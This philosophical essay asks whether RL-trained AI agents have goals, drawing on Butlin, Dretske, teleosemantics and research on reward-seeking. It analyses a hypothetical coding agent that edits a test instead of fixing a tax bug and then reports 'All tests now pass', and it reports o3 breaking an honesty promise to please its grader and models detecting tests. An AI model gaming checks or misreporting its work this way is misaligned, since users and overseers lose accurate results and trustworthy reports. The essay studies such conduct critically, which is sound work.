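K is one part of a model and, whatever it means, has no goal. A part can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. A goal is an outcome that a whole system acts to bring about, and we can judge the system's actions by whether they achieve it. If training can give K a function, perhaps it can also give the model a goal. But the people who design, train and use the model also have purposes, which may conflict with each other and with any goal the model has.

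### Functions and goals

Butlin starts from the idea that there must be some standard by which an agent's activity succeeds or fails. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but it isn't supposed to achieve anything, so it isn't an agent. A heart is supposed to pump blood, but it isn't an agent either, so agency must require more than such a standard.

Dretske thought that it required learning. On his account, an output of a system is an action if it meets three conditions:

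1. Inner states of some type R correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

The rat that learned to press a lever when a light was on meets all three conditions, so Dretske would say thought governs its pressing.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. It learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by gradient descent on correctly labeled pictures. Some pattern of activity presumably came to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training preserved the weights through which the pattern produced the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet just labels one picture after another, and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

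According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output for the sake of what it leads to. Its answer about one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and during training it is given the right answer every time. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its outputs affect what it faces next. Butlin's example is a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. A move that does not change the score may still be the only way to reach a part of the game where there are points to win.

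Butlin therefore revises Dretske's theory to say that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and have the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

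### Credit for a step that earns nothing

The Atari system used a method called Q-learning, which shows how a step can come to be worth taking for what follows it. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it moves that estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward it has just received. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

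Suppose a program is standing in a room with two doors. One door earns 5 points and ends the game. The other earns nothing and leads to a corridor with a key in it, and the program has already learned that picking up the key is worth 10. Its estimate for the corridor door is still 0. If γ is 0.9, the error when it goes through that door is

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.

If the program corrects its estimate by the whole error, the corridor door is now worth 9, and the program will choose it over the door worth 5. If it corrects by only half the error, the estimate rises to 4.5, which is still below 5. But if the program tries the corridor again, the error is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and the estimate rises to 6.75. Earlier steps can gain value in the same way. Once the corridor door is worth 9, a step that leads to the room is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

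The program now enters the corridor because entering it led to a key worth 10 points. Butlin thinks this sort of explanation involves a goal as well as functions, because it explains a sequence of outputs by the reward they bring over an episode, and only the whole system goes through episodes.

The theory excludes some systems that might look like agents. A program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns which pays best isn't an agent, because its choices don't change what it faces next. A program that works out the best route through a maze from a map its programmer supplied isn't one either, because it hasn't learned anything. A system that stops learning after training is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process.

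Butlin's most doubtful verdict concerns mimics. Suppose engineers record what the corridor program does in every room, then train a second network to give the same outputs, as they would train AlexNet. The second network plays the game just as well. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it was trained by comparing its outputs with a list of right answers, regardless of what those outputs led to. This is Swampman's problem again, in a form that engineers could easily produce. A historical theorist might do better to say that the mimic derives its goal from the original, since it goes through the corridor door because the original did, and the original did so because of the key.

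### What changed for language models

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents. Pre-training gives a model the right next word each time, and the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next, so training never favours a word for what it makes possible later. The model can still look like an agent when someone uses it to write a paragraph, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

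Butlin noted that developers had already fine-tuned some models by reinforcement, using people's judgements of their answers. Whether this is enough depends on what we count as an output. If the output is a whole answer, the training resembles the slot machines, since the next question doesn't depend on the last answer. If each word is an output, early words shape later ones and the score comes at the end, so training can favour words for what they lead to.

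Developers now also train models by reinforcement on tasks with many steps. A model learning to write software might open a file, run a command, read the error message and change a line of code, and get a reward at the end if the program passes its tests. Reading the error message earns no reward in itself, like going through the corridor door. Training on a final score resembles Monte Carlo control, in which a system records how much reward followed each action and favours the actions with the best average. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, even though the system need not represent where its actions lead. So, by Butlin's test, language models trained in this way are agents, at least on tasks like the ones they trained on. The 2022 verdict still holds for a model that has had only pre-training.

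Butlin's test is for minimal agency, which an Atari-playing system can have. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) adds that a system can act for reasons if it can use a model of its environment to work out where its actions would lead. A coding model that considers what changing a line would do, and changes it for that reason, seems to qualify. This gives us grounds for saying that the model has a goal, but not for saying which goal it has.

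### Five answers about one agent

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on broken programs. Each program comes with tests, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass when it finishes. A shopkeeper then asks it to repair a program that should add 10 per cent tax to every order. For an order of £100, the program gives a total of £100, but the test expects £110. The agent edits the test to expect £100, so the test passes but the shop still undercharges.

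Whether the agent has succeeded depends on its goal, and at least five things might determine what that is.

| What determines the goal | The goal | Did the edit achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | a repaired program | no |
| The reward signal | as much reward as possible | it would have in training, but nothing in the shop gives rewards |
| The effects that training reinforced | whatever earned reward in training | this depends on how the agent earned it |
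| The user's purpose | correct totals | no |
| The aim that the agent represents | the outcome that guides its choices | this depends on what it was trying to do |

The designer's intention can give the agent a function, as it can give a box the function of detecting ghosts, but it doesn't give the agent a goal. If a slip in the company's code had rewarded the agent for deleting programs, it might have learned to delete them skillfully, and nobody could have predicted its next move from the company's intentions.

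Many researchers in reinforcement learning would look to the reward signal instead. They accept the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recommend caution about this hypothesis, citing a proof that a reward function can capture someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that the person can rank any two outcomes or count them as equally good.

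The company might not be able to do this. It might want its agent to pass tests and to be honest about how it passed them, without having a rate at which it would trade one for the other. A single reward forces the company to choose a rate. If the agent gets 1 for passing and loses 0.2 for a misleading report, then a misleading report increases the agent's expected reward whenever it raises the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points.

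Even if designers could always express what they want as a reward, the agent might not want the reward. Natural selection favoured the desire for sex because sex produced descendants, but the desire is not for descendants. Similarly, reward may explain why an agent has certain habits even if the agent never represents reward.

On the next view, the goal is whatever effect training reinforced. This is close to Papineau's account of desire, and it implies that we have to know how the agent earned its rewards. Suppose it earned 1,000 of them. If the company had locked the test files, the agent earned every reward by repairing a program, and editing a test would be new behavior. If the files were open and the agent earned 300 of its rewards by editing tests, then not all its successes came from repairing programs. Even with the files locked, the goal is still unclear, because every repaired program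 also passed its tests, so training reinforced both effects.

The user's purpose, like the deployment functions of an AI system, can apply from the first day of use. It is a good standard for judging whether the agent helped. But if it also determined the agent's goal, the goal would change whenever the agent passed to a user with a different purpose, even if the agent's dispositions stayed the same. The same edit would be a success if a thief were using the agent to get a discount.

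Users have more influence if their reactions determine which agents survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent as having many copies, and people's rewards determine which copies stay in use. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and chooses between doing the task and doing something else. A lineage dies out if all its copies make the choice that people don't reward that time.

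Suppose people reward doing the task 70 per cent of the time, and only rewarded copies survive to be copied. A lineage that always does the task ends the first time people want something else. If each copy instead does the task with probability *f*, then over ten typical generations the lineage grows or shrinks in proportion to *f*⁷ × (1 − *f*)³, which is about 0.0022 if *f* is 0.7, 0.0010 if it is 0.5 and 0.0005 if it is 0.9. So selection favours copies that do the task 70 per cent of the time.

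A copy like this does what people want on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of occasions, whereas one that always did the task would be right on 70 per cent. The people in the example do all the selecting, yet the resulting agent serves them less well than it could. Users' purposes therefore differ from the effects of their rewards, even when nobody else is involved.

That leaves the aim that the agent itself represents. Two agents could make the same edit to the shopkeeper's test with different aims. One is trying to get the test to pass. The other is trying to repair the program, but it believes that the shop's prices already include tax, so it concludes that the test is wrong. The first agent achieves its aim and the second fails. If the shopkeeper explained that the prices don't include tax, only the second agent would have a reason to undo the edit.

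This answer fits the idea of a goal best, because it concerns what the agent is acting to bring about. But it is incomplete, because something has to determine what the agent's inner states represent. If teleosemantics is right, what they represent depends on the agent's training history and on how those states now combine with its beliefs, as it did for the desire for sex.

### The coin at the end of the level

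It can be hard to infer an agent's goal from its training history. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through levels. The agent got its reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use this as an example of a system that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Researchers call such cases goal misgeneralisation.

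The difficulty is the same as with the frog, because two properties always occurred together. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 levels, and each coin is worth 10 points. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks coins and one that seeks the end both get 10,000 points. The agent got the coin by reaching the end, so both the coin and the end belong to the chain of causes that led to reward, as the fly's appearance and its food value do. If the designers put the coin elsewhere in 20 of the levels, an agent that seeks the end gets 9,800 points. Training now favours seeking coins, but only by 2 per cent, which may not be enough if the agent learns to recognise coins less easily than the wall at the end.

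We can't tell from the points alone whether the CoinRun agent had the goal of getting coins. The case of the kimu, who follow red things and ignore the snorf, suggests looking at what the agent responds to. If an agent goes wherever the end of the level is and doesn't change course for a coin, then the end of the level, not the coin, explains what it does. Its goal is then to reach the end, or perhaps just to go as far right as possible, and it has failed only by the designers' standard. This is a better answer than saying that the agent had the goal of getting coins, since the coin earned the reward, but was bad at finding them in unfamiliar places.

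A system can make the same sort of mistake without having a goal. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, which learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Like AlexNet, it had no goal. We can ask what its inner states represented, but it would be misleading to say it wanted to find the right hospital.

### Models that follow the grader

Separating a language model's possible goals is much harder than moving the coin, because the process that scores its work, known as the grader, usually rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In an ordinary coding task, such a model may behave exactly like one that aims to please its developers.

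Their solution is to leave the task alone and change the model's beliefs. The experiment works as follows:

1. They take two copies of the same model.
2. They write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy describe a grader that prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The documents for the other copy swap the two preferences.
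3. They fine-tune each copy on its documents, so that it comes to believe them.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents have to mention both authorities. In early trials, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one authority at a time, and the models tended to assume that the others would agree. If the documents mention only that the grader likes a certain style of code, a model may use that style because it expects users to like it too.

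The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
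|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference in each case. So the late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, regardless of what it thought its developers wanted. It was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a test of its honesty alone could have given a reassuring result.

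The researchers also looked at preferences that don't matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities changed little. In a separate test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 in a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

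This is good evidence that some models' behavior depends on their beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence about how common this is. The trend varied from task to task, and reading thousands of strange documents may change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about graders. In the early version of o3, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because both kept mentioning honesty. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning doesn't always turn models into reward-seekers.

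The experiment also shows that the reward signal and the agent's own aim are separate candidates, though they can coincide. Reward shaped both o3 and Olmo, but only a model that represents the grader, and acts on that representation, has the grader's approval as its goal. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A teleosemanticist would look for this kind of evidence, since it suggests that the representation helped the model get reward by keeping track of the grader.

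### Why training might favour following the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. The researchers set out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait and checked it against several training runs. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

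To see why, suppose a model gets 1,000 rewards. If they all come from one kind of task, training can reinforce a task-specific trick up to 1,000 times. If they come from 100 kinds of task, with ten rewards each, training can reinforce each such trick only ten times, but all 1,000 rewards can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reasoning about reward could start out very rare and still take over, as long as the training was varied enough.

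Dretske thought that learning ever more ways to detect a chair could make an internal state represent the chair rather than the pattern on the retina. Varied training may similarly make a model's goal about the grader's approval, because reward is no longer tied to any particular kind of success and approval is all that the successes still have in common.

But the tasks may have something else in common. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, then doing what the developers intend also works on every task, so variety doesn't favour satisfying the grader over doing what the developers intend. Training pushes the model towards the grader only where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend, for instance when a program passes its tests without working. So adding new kinds of task won't necessarily help unless their graders are also better.

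### Reading goals from behaviour

Højmark and colleagues ask how a model's actions would change if its beliefs changed, as an interpretationist would, so they don't need a theory of selected functions to interpret their results. On an interpretationist view such as Dennett's, a system wants whatever makes the best sense of what it does, and would do, given its beliefs. On this view, the late version of o3 wants the grader's approval, since this desire best explains when it breaks its promise.

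We can use this approach even when a model's training is secret. It also lets us say that a model wants different things in different settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain range of tasks, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but try to please people in conversation. An interpretationist need not insist that either is what the model *really* wants.

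The method has trouble with models that recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe one that chose the users' preference over the grader's, and wrote in its reasoning that graders would reward this choice. We would have concluded from the choice alone that it wanted to help users. An interpretationist can reply that we should look at more situations, including ones where the model doesn't think anyone is watching, but unwatched situations are the hardest to arrange.

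Two models with different goals may behave alike until their grader loses its power over them. One might have approval as its final goal. The other might seek approval only because low scores would probably lead to retraining, which would stop it from achieving some other goal.

An interpretationist also has to distinguish a model that is mistaken about how to get what it wants from one that wants something else. Suppose a coding agent always deletes a certain kind of comment, which makes its programs slightly worse by anyone's standard. Perhaps it wants to write good programs and is wrong about these comments, or perhaps it wants good programs without them. Both interpretations predict its behaviour equally well. If training rewarded the agent for deleting another kind of comment, and it confuses the two kinds, that history is a reason to call the deletions a mistake. So even an interpretationist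 should want to know how developers trained a model, at least as evidence of what it wants.

### An agent that works as selected

Suppose that the shopkeeper's agent learned in training to edit tests, because the files were open and editing them earned rewards. When it edits the shopkeeper's test, it is doing exactly what training reinforced, and no part of it has broken down. If standards came only from selection, nothing would have gone wrong in the agent, and any failure would lie in the company's choice of reward. The same objection came up about reasoning in the example of the gullible robot. It is more convincing here because the agent may not even have a false belief, since it may know that the program is still broken.

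The shopkeeper has a complaint, so the agent must have failed to meet a standard that doesn't depend on what training reinforced. The company's intention that the agent repair programs sets one such standard, and the shopkeeper's request that it repair this one sets another. The agent's own aim might set a third. If it was trying to repair the program and did so badly, it fell short of that aim too, but if it only wanted the test to pass, it succeeded.

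Whether this is a malfunction depends on which function we mean. The agent fails to do what its designers made it for, like a corkscrew that can't open bottles. But it does what its training selected for, which is why it has its present habits. The two standards can even conflict. Suppose a damaged file changes a few weights in one copy of the agent, so that it no longer edits tests and has to repair the programs instead. That copy is malfunctioning by the standard of its training, but it does what its designers intended, and it is the only copy the shopkeeper should use.

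None of this shows what the agent ought to do. Suppose the late version of o3 had the goal of getting the grader's approval and worked just as its training had shaped it. It still broke a promise. If it ought to have kept the promise, that is because of what a promise is or what dishonesty does to people, not because of anything in the history of its weights. Even if you doubt that a language model can owe anything to anyone, you could hold that nobody ought to rely on such a model without checking its work, and this "ought" doesn't come from selection either.

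Inferring obligations from the designer's intention would be just as wrong. If the company had built the agent to hide faults from customers, the customers would not have to accept that as a reason for hiding them. The company's intention matters in the shopkeeper's case mainly because the shopkeeper relied on it.

### Whether the agent is honest

After editing the test, the agent reports, "All tests now pass." This is true, but the shopkeeper will probably conclude that the program now charges tax. Demski uses teleosemantics to explain what might be wrong with such a report.

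On Demski's account, a map is about a city because somebody has adjusted the map to fit the city. Fit alone isn't enough, since the city fits the map equally well but isn't about the map, because nobody has adjusted the city to fit it. Similarly, honest speakers choose their words to fit the facts, while liars choose theirs to make the listener believe something they don't believe themselves.

Demski also argues that an agent that chooses everything it does for its consequences can still make statements with meaning in the teleosemantic sense, because accuracy can be a reliable subgoal. An agent that wants a bridge to stay up, for example, has good reason to give the other engineers accurate measurements. Demski is responding to the worry that such an agent would choose its words only for their effects on the listener and never for their accuracy, which would seem to leave its statements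 without meaning.

If a statement meant only what its speaker adjusted it to fit, something said purely to manipulate people would have no meaning, and so couldn't be false. But many lies are false statements of this sort. Demski therefore distinguishes what speakers are trying to convey from what their words mean in the community that uses them. A community that speaks the same language is making a shared map of the world, and it protects the map by exposing lies and correcting misused words. Demski suggests that making AI systems honest is partly a matter of working out how to admit them to such a community.

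To tell whether a system is deceiving someone, we need to know what it believes as well as what it says, and training on people's approval makes the two more likely to differ. If judges reward reports that sound reassuring, training selects reports for reassuring people, and the reports will be accurate only when the truth happens to be reassuring. The words keep their ordinary English meanings, so we can still check them against the facts. But that isn't enough in the shopkeeper's case, because the tests do pass. We would also have to know whether the agent believed the program was still broken, and whether it chose its report to make the shopkeeper think otherwise.
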